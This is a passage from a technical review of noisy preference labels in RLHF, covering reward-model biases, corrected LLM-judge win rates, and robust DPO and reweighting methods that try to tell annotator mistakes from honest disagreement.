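Some of the bias seems to come from a slight skew in the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one response had jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

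To remove the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on new examples. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

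These two increases may come from the new examples, which penalised lists and flattery by always putting the feature in the losing response. Before the retraining, the reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and chose flattery less often. With only 100 pairs per feature, changes of 3 to 5 points could also be partly chance.

### Reward models that penalise length

Developers can overcorrect for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, including the model that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. For each problem they collected an incorrect solution and a concise correct one, both averaging about 180 words, and a verbose version of the correct one, averaging 477. They measured how often each model scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. An unbiased model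 would do equally well with both versions.

| Reward model | Concise, original | Verbose, original | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

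DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time when that was also the longest. The four newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell 25 points when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses.

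The last two columns show the results of a correction inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents the response as a list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues average h over verbose solutions and again over concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction d that represents verbosity. They then remove the part of h that lies along it:

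h_corrected = h − (d·h) d

If h were (3, 4) and d were (1, 0), the corrected h would be (0, 4). The model computes its score from the corrected h. The correction works whether the model rewards or penalises verbosity, because it removes the information about verbosity. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the gap between concise and verbose solutions fell from 25 points to 6.

The same technique nearly removed a bias against admitting doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. After the correction, accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every model. Without the correction, a developer who used such a reward model to label data would teach the trained model to sound certain.

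The order of the answer options within a multiple-choice question can affect a reward model, even though the order of the two responses can't. All five models were more accurate when the right option was in some positions than in others. The correction significantly reduced this form of position bias for three of them.

The correction failed for sycophancy. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of agreement with users' wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0% after the correction, but its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. A single direction seems to represent agreement in both cases, so removing it also removes useful information.

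### A length correction that fails within prompts

A length correction can reduce length bias across a whole dataset and still fail on the pairs it is meant to correct. Fein and colleagues showed this by applying the regression method of Huang and colleagues to 64 responses for each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. With all responses pooled, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five reward models had slightly favoured longer responses to the same prompt but favoured shorter ones after the correction.

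The pooled trend mixes differences between responses with differences between prompts. Suppose harder maths problems get longer solutions and lower scores, so that across problems the average score falls by 0.5 for every 100 words, but length has no effect on score among solutions to the same problem. The regression treats the overall trend as a length penalty, so it adds 0.5 points to a solution that is 100 words longer than its rival and creates a preference for length that the reward model didn't have.

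The maths results fit this explanation. Four of the reward models had almost no correlation between score and length within a question, and the regression raised it to between 0.07 and 0.15. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions, the regression lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, whereas the correction by Fein and colleagues raised it to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa; the accuracy of the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

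Comparing scores across prompts is especially unreliable with reward models, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. Predicting the margin between two responses to the same prompt from their difference in length, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-4, removes these constants, but it still applies one trend to every prompt. If extra length is useful in tutorials but not in answers to yes-or-no questions, the correction will be too strong for tutorials and too weak for yes-or-no questions.

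### Correcting a win rate

Often a developer only wants to know how often a new model's answer beats the baseline's. They can estimate this from the judge's overall error rates, without identifying the biases that cause them. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for correcting estimates from imperfect tests.

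The formula needs two numbers, which the developer estimates on comparisons that people have also judged. Sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that the judge says yes when people think the new answer is better. Specificity, q₀, is the probability that it says no when people think the new answer is worse. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth. If the new model's true win rate is θ, the judge says yes to a share q₁ of the wins and a share 1 − q₀ of the losses. Its overall rate of yes verdicts is therefore

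p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge's raw win rate is 70%, its sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.75. The corrected win rate is (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

The uncorrected rate can also be too high. If the same judge assessed a weaker model with a true win rate of 30%, the uncorrected rate would be 43%. The judge's errors pull both models' rates towards the middle, so a true gap of 45 points is measured as 27.

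### Why a corrected rate doesn't find the wrong labels

The same numbers give a confidence for each type of verdict. The table applies them to 1,600 comparisons.

| Judge's verdict | New answer is better | New answer is worse | Total | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,020 | 100 | 1,120 | 91% |
| No | 180 | 300 | 480 | 62.5% |
| Total | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 | 82.5% |

A yes has a confidence of 1,020/1,120, or 91%, and a no has a confidence of 300/480, or 62.5%. These figures depend on the new model's win rate as well as the judge. For the weaker model, with its 30% win rate, a yes would be right only 59% of the time and a no 92% of the time.

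The correction moved the win rate from 70% to 75% because the judge missed 180 wins and wrongly awarded 100, a difference of 80. It doesn't identify which 280 labels are wrong. A developer who changed 80 random "no" verdicts to "yes" would get the right win rate, but on average 30 of those changes would fix a wrong label and 50 would make a correct one wrong, raising the number of wrong labels from 280 to 300. Finding the errors requires a confidence estimate that varies from pair to pair.

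### Using a small human sample

The corrected win rate also has a wide margin of error, because q₀ and q₁ are estimates. If n is the number of judge verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-judged wins and losses used to estimate q₁ and q₀, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 affects the variance most. When the judge is little better than chance, this divisor is close to 0 and the variance becomes very large. Lee and colleagues reduce the variance by starting with a small pilot sample and then collecting more human-judged wins or losses, whichever would reduce it more.

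Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many judge verdicts with a few human ones. The developer draws a random sample of the new comparisons, has people judge them, and measures how far the judge's rate differs from theirs. That difference then corrects the judge's rate on the rest:

θ = judge's rate on all other comparisons + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge labels 70% of the large set "yes". If people label 75% of the sample "yes" and the judge labels 70% of it "yes", the estimate is 70% + (75% − 70%) = 75%.

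The next table compares the approaches for the example judge, using 1,600 verdicts from the judge alone and 200 other comparisons that both the judge and people evaluated. The human sample contains 150 wins and 50 losses.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The 200 human verdicts alone | ±6.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±9.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.2 points |
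| Prediction-powered inference, judge's verdicts weighted by 0.48 | ±5.1 points |

The judge adds little here. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone, and even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would only reduce its margin of error to 8.7 points. Lee and colleagues identify conditions under which their estimate is more precise than human labels alone, but this judge makes too many errors to meet them. Giving its verdicts about half weight in prediction-powered inference improves on the human labels alone, but only by about a point.

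The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful than prediction-powered inference when there are no human verdicts on the new model. A developer can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on earlier comparisons and reuse them, because the formula allows the new model to have a different win rate. Prediction-powered inference needs human verdicts on a sample of the same comparisons it corrects.

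### When the judge's error rates change

Lee and colleagues describe their estimate as unbiased even when the new comparisons differ from the old ones. This holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and a judge's biases can change both. Suppose a new model writes such long answers that the judge's specificity drops from 0.75 to 0.55. If the model truly wins half its comparisons, the judge picks it 65% of the time, and the formula with the old specificity gives 67%, which is slightly further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure.

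Error rates that differ between types of prompt cause a similar problem. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 on coding questions, but 0.75 and 0.55 on requests for advice. If each type supplies half of the wins and half of the losses in the human-judged data, the averages are 0.85 and 0.75. If a new model is tested only on advice and wins 30% of comparisons, correcting with these averages would give a win rate of 48%. The correction can still be wrong when the mix of prompts stays the same. A model that wins 50% on coding and 10% on advice has an overall win rate of 30%, but the correction gives 40%.

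Prediction-powered inference avoids both errors because people label a random sample of the new comparisons, and the method needs only the average difference between their labels and the judge's. The alternative is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each type of prompt.

Separate estimates matter even more for individual labels. If the new model wins 75% of comparisons on both types, a "no" from this judge is right 86% of the time on coding and 42% on advice. A developer relying on the pooled confidence of 62.5% would keep all of these labels, but reversing the ones on advice would make them right more often.

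## Can a mistaken label be told from a contested one?

Reversing a label makes sense if the annotator made a mistake, but if the label records what a minority of people want, reversing it removes their preference from the data. The labels alone are usually not enough to tell which is the case.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B (p = 0.9), but annotators record the opposite of what they prefer 20% of the time (ε = 0.2). By the flip-rate formula from earlier, the share of labels that favour A is q = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

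If 74% of people prefer A and nobody makes mistakes, the share is also 0.74. More labels would measure q more precisely but would never separate the two cases. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When q is 0.74, any flip rate from 0 to 0.26 fits the labels, with a true preference between 0.74 and 1. Therefore, p and ε are not identifiable.

With the 20% flip rate, 18% of all labels favour B by mistake and 8% favour B because the annotator prefers it. A label that favours B therefore has a 69% chance of being a mistake, compared with 0 if there are no flips.

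Agreement rates are also ambiguous. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The rate would be about 73% if everyone preferred the same response in each pair but each annotator chose the other one by mistake 16% of the time. It would also be about 73% if nobody made mistakes and people's preferences split 84 to 16 on every pair.

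Asking the same people twice helps distinguish mistaken labels from contested ones, but adding votes from new people doesn't. If preferences are stable, an annotator with a 20% slip rate gives the same answer both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, while one who never slips always repeats the answer. The test isn't perfect, because people who remember their first answer may repeat a mistake, and people also change their minds.

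A clean sample can also reveal the flip rate if it pairs annotators' original labels with their own carefully checked preferences. If the clean labels come from an expert instead, every honest disagreement with the expert counts as a mistake.

The last option is to assume something about the noise, such as that the flip rate ε is the same for every pair. The expected share of votes for a response then can't exceed 1 − ε, so if 97% of a large crowd agrees on one pair, the flip rate is at most about 3%. But people probably make fewer mistakes on easy pairs, so this can underestimate the flip rate on hard ones.

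### Error rates from overlapping labels

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's error rate without knowing the right answers. They designed it for medical records, in which several clinicians may describe the same patient differently. The method assumes that each item has one right label and that annotators make errors independently.

A simple case shows why overlapping labels are enough. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. If annotator i is right with probability a_i whichever response is better, the agreement rate g_ij between two annotators satisfies

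2g_ij − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a_1 − 1)² = 0.64. If annotator 1 is better than chance, a_1 is therefore 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

Dawid and Skene's method handles any number of annotators and lets each one have a different error rate for each label. It starts with rough labels, such as the majority's, and estimates the error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the values settle. If annotator 1 chooses A and the other two choose B, the odds for A are 9 × (1/4) × (3/7), or 0.96, so the more accurate annotator's vote almost offsets the votes of the two less accurate ones.

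The assumption that each comparison has one right label may not hold for preferences. Suppose seven of ten annotators always prefer the longer response and three always prefer the shorter one. No one has made a mistake, but the method would estimate that the three are almost always wrong and count each of their votes as evidence for the response they rejected.

Annotators with different preferences disagree in a pattern, which random slips would not produce. A developer could check whether features such as response length predict an annotator's dissenting votes. This check can mislead, because an annotator who picks the shorter response to save reading time produces the same pattern as one who likes short answers. It also requires a record of who labelled each pair, and enough pairs labelled by several annotators.

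### Labels that ten reward models contradict

When each pair has only one label, a model's prediction can replace the other annotators' votes. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the training data. For each pair, they averaged the models' margins in favour of the recorded winner and called this average the preference strength.

The average margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had been trained to prefer the recorded winner in every pair. For other pairs it was close to 0. In one of these, where a user asked for help with a running routine and both responses only asked what kind the user wanted, the average margin was 0.0027.

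Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 relabel a validation set and compared its choices with the original labels, in groups of 500 pairs.

| Preference strength | Original labels that match GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Lowest 500 pairs | 16.4% |
| Pairs near 0 | 54.4% |
| Highest 500 pairs | 95.6% |

Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. When they reversed the labels in the weakest 20% and retrained, accuracy improved, though they show the gain only in a chart.

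They interpret the weakest labels as incorrect, but disagreement between people could produce the same results as mistakes. Suppose that no annotator made a mistake and people split 80 to 20 on every pair. A fifth of the labels would record the minority's choice. Reward models that had learned the majority's preferences would give those labels negative margins, and GPT-4 would reject most of them if it shared those preferences. Reversing them would also raise accuracy on test labels that mostly follow the majority.

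The test data adds to the doubt, because Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4 cleaned the validation set used in their analysis. Part of the gain may therefore come from moving the labels closer to GPT-4's preferences. The experiment shows that ensemble margins can find labels that a stronger model would reverse, but not whether the original annotators would reverse them too.

### Confident margins on contested pairs

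Honest disagreement is common enough to take the second explanation seriously. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where people reported only ties or slight preferences. They read a sample of the contested pairs and assigned one or more likely causes to each.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
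|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotation errors. Their evidence shows that most contested pairs offer a plausible reason to disagree, but it can't show how often annotators made mistakes, because mistakes can't be detected from the responses. If someone clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, the error would appear in this table as a preference about length.

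They also tested whether reward models' margins distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings gave an average margin of 1.57 to pairs on which annotators agreed. The average was 1.22 for contested pairs, and 1.34 for those where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, which is 85% of the margin for agreed pairs. Training on each annotator's label separately made the margins smaller overall, but those for contested and agreed pairs were still similar.

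Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large reward model, had a similar problem with ties. It gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed on a preference and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

A large margin against a label is weak evidence of a mistake. If a reward model's margins are nearly as large on contested pairs as on agreed ones, a filter based on those margins will flag labels that express a minority preference along with mistaken ones.

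### Learning how much people disagree

One remedy is to give the reward model a second output for disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response. Their AUROC for telling contested pairs from agreed ones was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (May 2026) shows that such a model has an identification problem of its own. If each response's reward follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, then

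P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Means that differ by 1, with standard deviations of 1, give a probability of 0.76. So do means that differ by 3 with standard deviations of 3. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes none of the predictions, so pairwise labels can't determine how large the spread is.

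The paper's solution is to add two labels, called anchors, to individual responses. They record whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles of the two probabilities, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds the first with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.5. The quantiles are 1 and 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1.

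The anchors in the experiments come from another reward model or from LLM judges, so the method needs no clean human labels. But each response gets one score, which the thresholds turn into two fixed labels, so the anchors contain no information about how much people disagree. The spread partly reflects how hard the scorer's category is to predict, and only the vote shares in the preference data reflect human disagreement.

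The results on single-label benchmarks were mixed. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, using anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a Brier score of 0.167 on RewardBench, compared with 0.209 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. On PPE-P, the score with anchors was slightly worse, at 0.239 compared with 0.236. Some of the improvement on RewardBench may come from the judge's information about good answers, which the Bradley-Terry model didn't have.

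Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, instead divide the labels into groups by the values behind them. The groups can come from annotators' written reasons, from a list of values drawn up by experts or from demographic data. The reward model takes the group as an input, and each group k has its own learned temperature u_k:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( [r(A, k) − r(B, k)] / u_k )

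The value groups for HH-RLHF came from existing tags that link each pair to a value. A line fitted to each group's reliability diagram would ideally have a slope of 1, and a slope above 1 means underconfidence. Without the groups, the slope averaged 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between groups. With them, it averaged 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and accuracy rose from 61% to 64%. A simpler model with a separate output for each group reached a slope of 0.96 and an accuracy of 63%, so most of the gain came from knowing the groups.

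This can turn apparent noise into predictable differences if someone supplies the value group for each new label. It doesn't separate mistakes from disagreement within a group. A group of careless annotators and a group of careful annotators who disagree among themselves would both get a high temperature.

### Training with a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate, they can correct the training loss without finding the individual mistakes. Write ℓ(m) for the usual loss, −log σ(m), where m is the margin in favour of the recorded winner. The corrected loss L should equal the clean loss on average over random flips, for both a label and its reverse:

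(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε) L(−m) + ε L(m) = ℓ(−m)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L(−m) and gives

L(m) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024. An earlier method, conservative DPO, uses a soft label of 1 − ε. A third option puts the flip formula inside the logarithm:

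loss = −log[ (1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m) ]

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this last loss and compares how strongly each method pushes the model towards the recorded winner. The table applies the paper's formulas to a flip rate of 20%.

| Margin in favour of the recorded winner | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Flip formula in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
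| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Robust DPO works even though it pushes hardest on the labels that contradict the model, because the errors cancel over many labels. Suppose the model correctly favours a response by a margin of 2, and two labels in ten are wrong. The eight correct labels each push the right way with a strength of 0.45, and the two wrong ones each push the other way with a strength of 1.21. The average push is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21, or 0.12, the same as from a clean label under DPO.

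The cancellation fails if the model memorises individual labels. The robust loss on a single label falls without limit as the margin grows, so the model can always lower it by becoming more confident. The conservative DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the probability is 0.8. The flip formula reduces a contradicted label's influence on training, on the assumption that the label is probably wrong.

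All three methods depend on the assumed flip rate. If people honestly split 74 to 26 and the developer assumes 20% of the labels are flipped, robust DPO and the flip formula both produce a target preference of 0.9. The correction then removes most of the minority's influence.

### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or difficult responses than on short, easy ones. Xu and colleagues therefore use a logistic regression to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Its inputs are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the model, and DPO rewards. They first train the regression using the partly trained language model's preferences, then alternate between updating the language model and the regression.

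When the estimated flip rate exceeds 0.5, the loss reverses the label. The method needs no clean labels, but its theory is somewhat circular. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the regression learns the right flip rates if the model's preferences are accurate, but a developer usually starts with neither accurate flip rates nor a model with accurate preferences.

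The inputs also make it easy to confuse mistakes with taste. Differences in length may cause errors, but Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common reason for disagreement. If a minority prefers short answers, the regression could assign a high flip rate to pairs that differ greatly in length.

The next table gives accuracy on a clean test set for models trained on UltraFeedback after Xu and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the training labels.

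| Model | Labels reversed | DPO | Robust DPO | Estimated flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |

The large gains at 40% depend on how the flips were made. Xu and colleagues reversed a label whenever a logistic model, based on the same kinds of feature, gave it a flip probability of 0.8 or more. The flips therefore followed a rule close to the kind the method was built to find, although the method could use only length in these tests. Before adding the flips, Xu and colleagues also removed pairs whose two scores differed by 0.5 or less, which took out many of the close comparisons that are easiest to mistake for errors.

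The first row is more relevant to real data because it uses the original labels. Accuracy was 4.8 points higher than with DPO, but the trained model's answers showed no benefit when judged by DeepSeek-V3. Against the starting model, the new method had a win rate of 66.9% and DPO had 67.0%.

### Learning weights without clean labels

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) starts from how label noise shifts the best margin. If the true preference for response A over response B is 0.9, DPO should learn a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. With 20% of the labels flipped, it learns log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. Weighting each label for A 3.16 times as much as each label for B returns the best margin to 2.20.

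Finding that ratio normally requires clean labels. In meta-learning, one step trains the language model with the current weight on each preference pair, and another adjusts those weights to improve the model's results on a small clean set. Qu and colleagues replace the clean set with a consistency test. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, and adjust the weights so that the model's confident preferences stay the same for the reworded prompt. A small network computes each pair's weight from the two responses' DPO rewards.

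The method was tested on Llama-2-7B with 20% to 40% of the labels reversed at random. GPT-5.1 compared the resulting model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Task | Labels reversed | Wins against DPO | Average weight, unflipped | Average weight, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 20% | 61.6% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| TL;DR summaries | 40% | 61.1% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
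| HH dialogue | 20% | 65.1% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| HH dialogue | 40% | 40.6% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The 40.6% win rate is better than it looks, because many comparisons were ties and wins exceeded losses by 24 percentage points. But flipped and unflipped labels had almost the same average weight in that setting, so most of the gain is unlikely to come from telling them apart. Using clean labels to adjust the weights gave similar results, with win rates of 39.0% in that setting and 62.6% for the summaries at the same flip rate.

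Consistency across reworded prompts shows that a model's preference is stable, not that it is correct. A model that has learned the majority's preference on length will apply it to the reworded prompts too. The method can then give minority labels low weights, as it does with flipped labels.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, identify suspect labels by comparing similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses a rating for each response instead of a preference between two. It matches recorded examples with the reward model's predictions, and the cost of a match is

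cost = squared distance between the two texts' embeddings + loss between the recorded and predicted ratings

Optimal transport matches all of the data with the least total mismatch. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data, so the examples that are hardest to match drop out of training. With κ at 0.8, a fifth of the data goes unused. The method needs no clean labels, but the developer has to choose κ, which means guessing what share of the labels is good. An honest minority rating is also hard to match if most similar responses have the opposite rating, so the method can drop it too.

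To show how common label noise is, Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. The last two figures are poor estimates of annotator error. HH-RLHF has about 169,000 pairs, but the test used 321,600 examples, which suggests that Pan and colleagues split each pair and labelled the winner good and the loser bad. A response can beat a worse one and still be bad, so Cleanlab could flag the "good" label even if the annotator's preference was correct.

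### What one annotation can reveal

The newest of these methods comes with a limit on what any method can do. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (October 2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a label that is equally likely to be flipped or not, on a pair whose true margin d is known. The best possible test of whether it was flipped is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

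This equals the share of people who prefer the less popular response, because their honest labels look the same as flipped ones. It is 10% for a true preference of 0.9 and 26% for the 0.74 split. Recovering every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n. With 60,000 pairs, that means a margin of 11, or near-total agreement on every pair.

Their method gives each label a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and models its probability as

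w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)

At a weight of 1, the label trains the model as in DPO. At 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it counts in reverse. With one free weight per label, the model could explain any dataset, so a penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1. (An older method, Crowd-BT, avoids this problem by using one weight per annotator.)

The method first trains the model with ordinary DPO. It then divides each margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread and lowers the weight of labels that the model contradicts by more than a chosen cutoff. If the cutoff is 1, a label with a scaled margin of −2 gets a weight of 0.73 in the first round. The model trains again with the new weights, and the weights of labels that it keeps contradicting strongly can fall to 0.

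Luo and colleagues prove that a simplified version finds the detectable flips even when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. They need no clean labels, but the first DPO fit has to point in the right direction. The proof also assumes that true preferences become more extreme as the dataset grows, so that almost every pair has a nearly unanimous winner and almost none are contested.

In their language model tests, Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels. Their method's win rate didn't fall as flips increased, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on the original labels. The higher win rate suggests that the method also changed how the model learned from the original labels. It may have corrected real mistakes, removed minority preferences or just limited overfitting, but the win rate doesn't show which.

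### Testing on real mistakes

Tests with injected flips are useful because the experimenter knows which labels changed. But they count every original label as correct, even those that were mistakes. And when the judge that scores the final answers shares the majority's taste, a method's score doesn't improve if it leaves a minority's label alone. A method can therefore recover from 40% random flips and still be unable to tell real mistakes from disagreement.

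A more direct test is to have the original annotators label the pairs again. Suppose a method flags 1,000 labels. The developer mixes those pairs with 1,000 unflagged ones and gives them all to the annotators, with the responses in a new order and enough time to read them. If annotators change 40% of the flagged labels and 10% of the others, the method is finding labels that people don't stand by. If they change 10% of both, the flagged labels are as stable as the rest, and the method is probably finding labels where people disagree with the model.

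## Does acting on confidence improve the trained model?

A developer with doubtful labels can give them less weight, drop them, or have people judge the pairs again. A simplified calculation shows how the best choice depends on the flip rate. Suppose 1,000 labels all bear on the same question, such as how much people value detail, and true preferences are close to even. A label with flip rate ε then carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one, so it is worth 0.64 clean labels at a flip rate of 10% and 0.16 at 30%. If the developer gives label i a weight w_i, the whole set is worth this many clean labels:

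N = [Σ w_i (1 − 2ε_i)]² / Σ w_i²

N is highest when each weight is proportional to 1 − 2ε. In the table, half the labels have a flip rate of 10% and the other half are more doubtful. Human annotators who relabel a pair also have a flip rate of 10%.

| Flip rate of the doubtful half | Keep all, equal weights | Drop the doubtful half | Best weights | People relabel the doubtful half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
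| 30% | 360 | 320 | 400 | 640 |
| 45% | 203 | 320 | 325 | 640 |
| 80% | 10 | 320 | 500 | 640 |

Dropping the doubtful half of the labels beats keeping everything only if that half's flip rate is above about 33%. The best weights never do worse than dropping, but setting them requires the actual flip rates, and so a calibrated confidence, while dropping only requires ranking the labels by confidence. In the last row the best weights are negative, which reverses the labels. Relabelling helps most but requires 500 human judgments.

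The calculation leaves out differences in subject. If the doubtful half contains all the requests for advice, dropping it also removes everything the model could have learned about advice.

### Weighting by a small model's confidence

Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO) comes close to the best weights in this calculation. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, start with a small pretrained model, OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it as a reward model on 30% of a dataset's human labels. The small model then labels the other 70% of the pairs by choosing the higher-scoring response. A larger model trains on these labels, with the loss for each pair multiplied by

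w = 2(σ(m) − 0.5)

where m is the small model's margin. The weight is 0 for a margin of 0, 0.46 for a margin of 1 and 0.76 for a margin of 2. Conformal Feedback Alignment, by contrast, weights a pair by the reliability of its answers.

If σ(m) is the true probability that the label is right, the flip rate ε is 1 − σ(m) and w equals 1 − 2ε, the best weight in the calculation above. An overconfident annotator would give almost every label a weight near 1, which removes most of the benefit of weighting.

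Afzali and colleagues call the weight "well-calibrated", but their only support for this is that it lies between 0 and 1. They report no ECE or reliability diagram. They print four pairs on which the small model's high-confidence prediction contradicted the human label, which suggests overconfidence. Two of these pairs have weights of 0.9995 and 0.9999, and a calibrated model would be wrong on at most one in 4,000 pairs with weights this high. Four examples are weak evidence, but the small models matched the human label on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs overall.

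Afzali and colleagues partly tested whether the size of the weights matters, or only their order, by training Qwen2.5-7B with each of four formulas based on the same margin. The last column gives the share of prompts, averaged over three datasets, on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above that of the same model before preference training.

| Weight | Margin 0.2 | Margin 1 | Margin 5 | Responses scored higher |
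|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(σ(m) − 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 72.7% |
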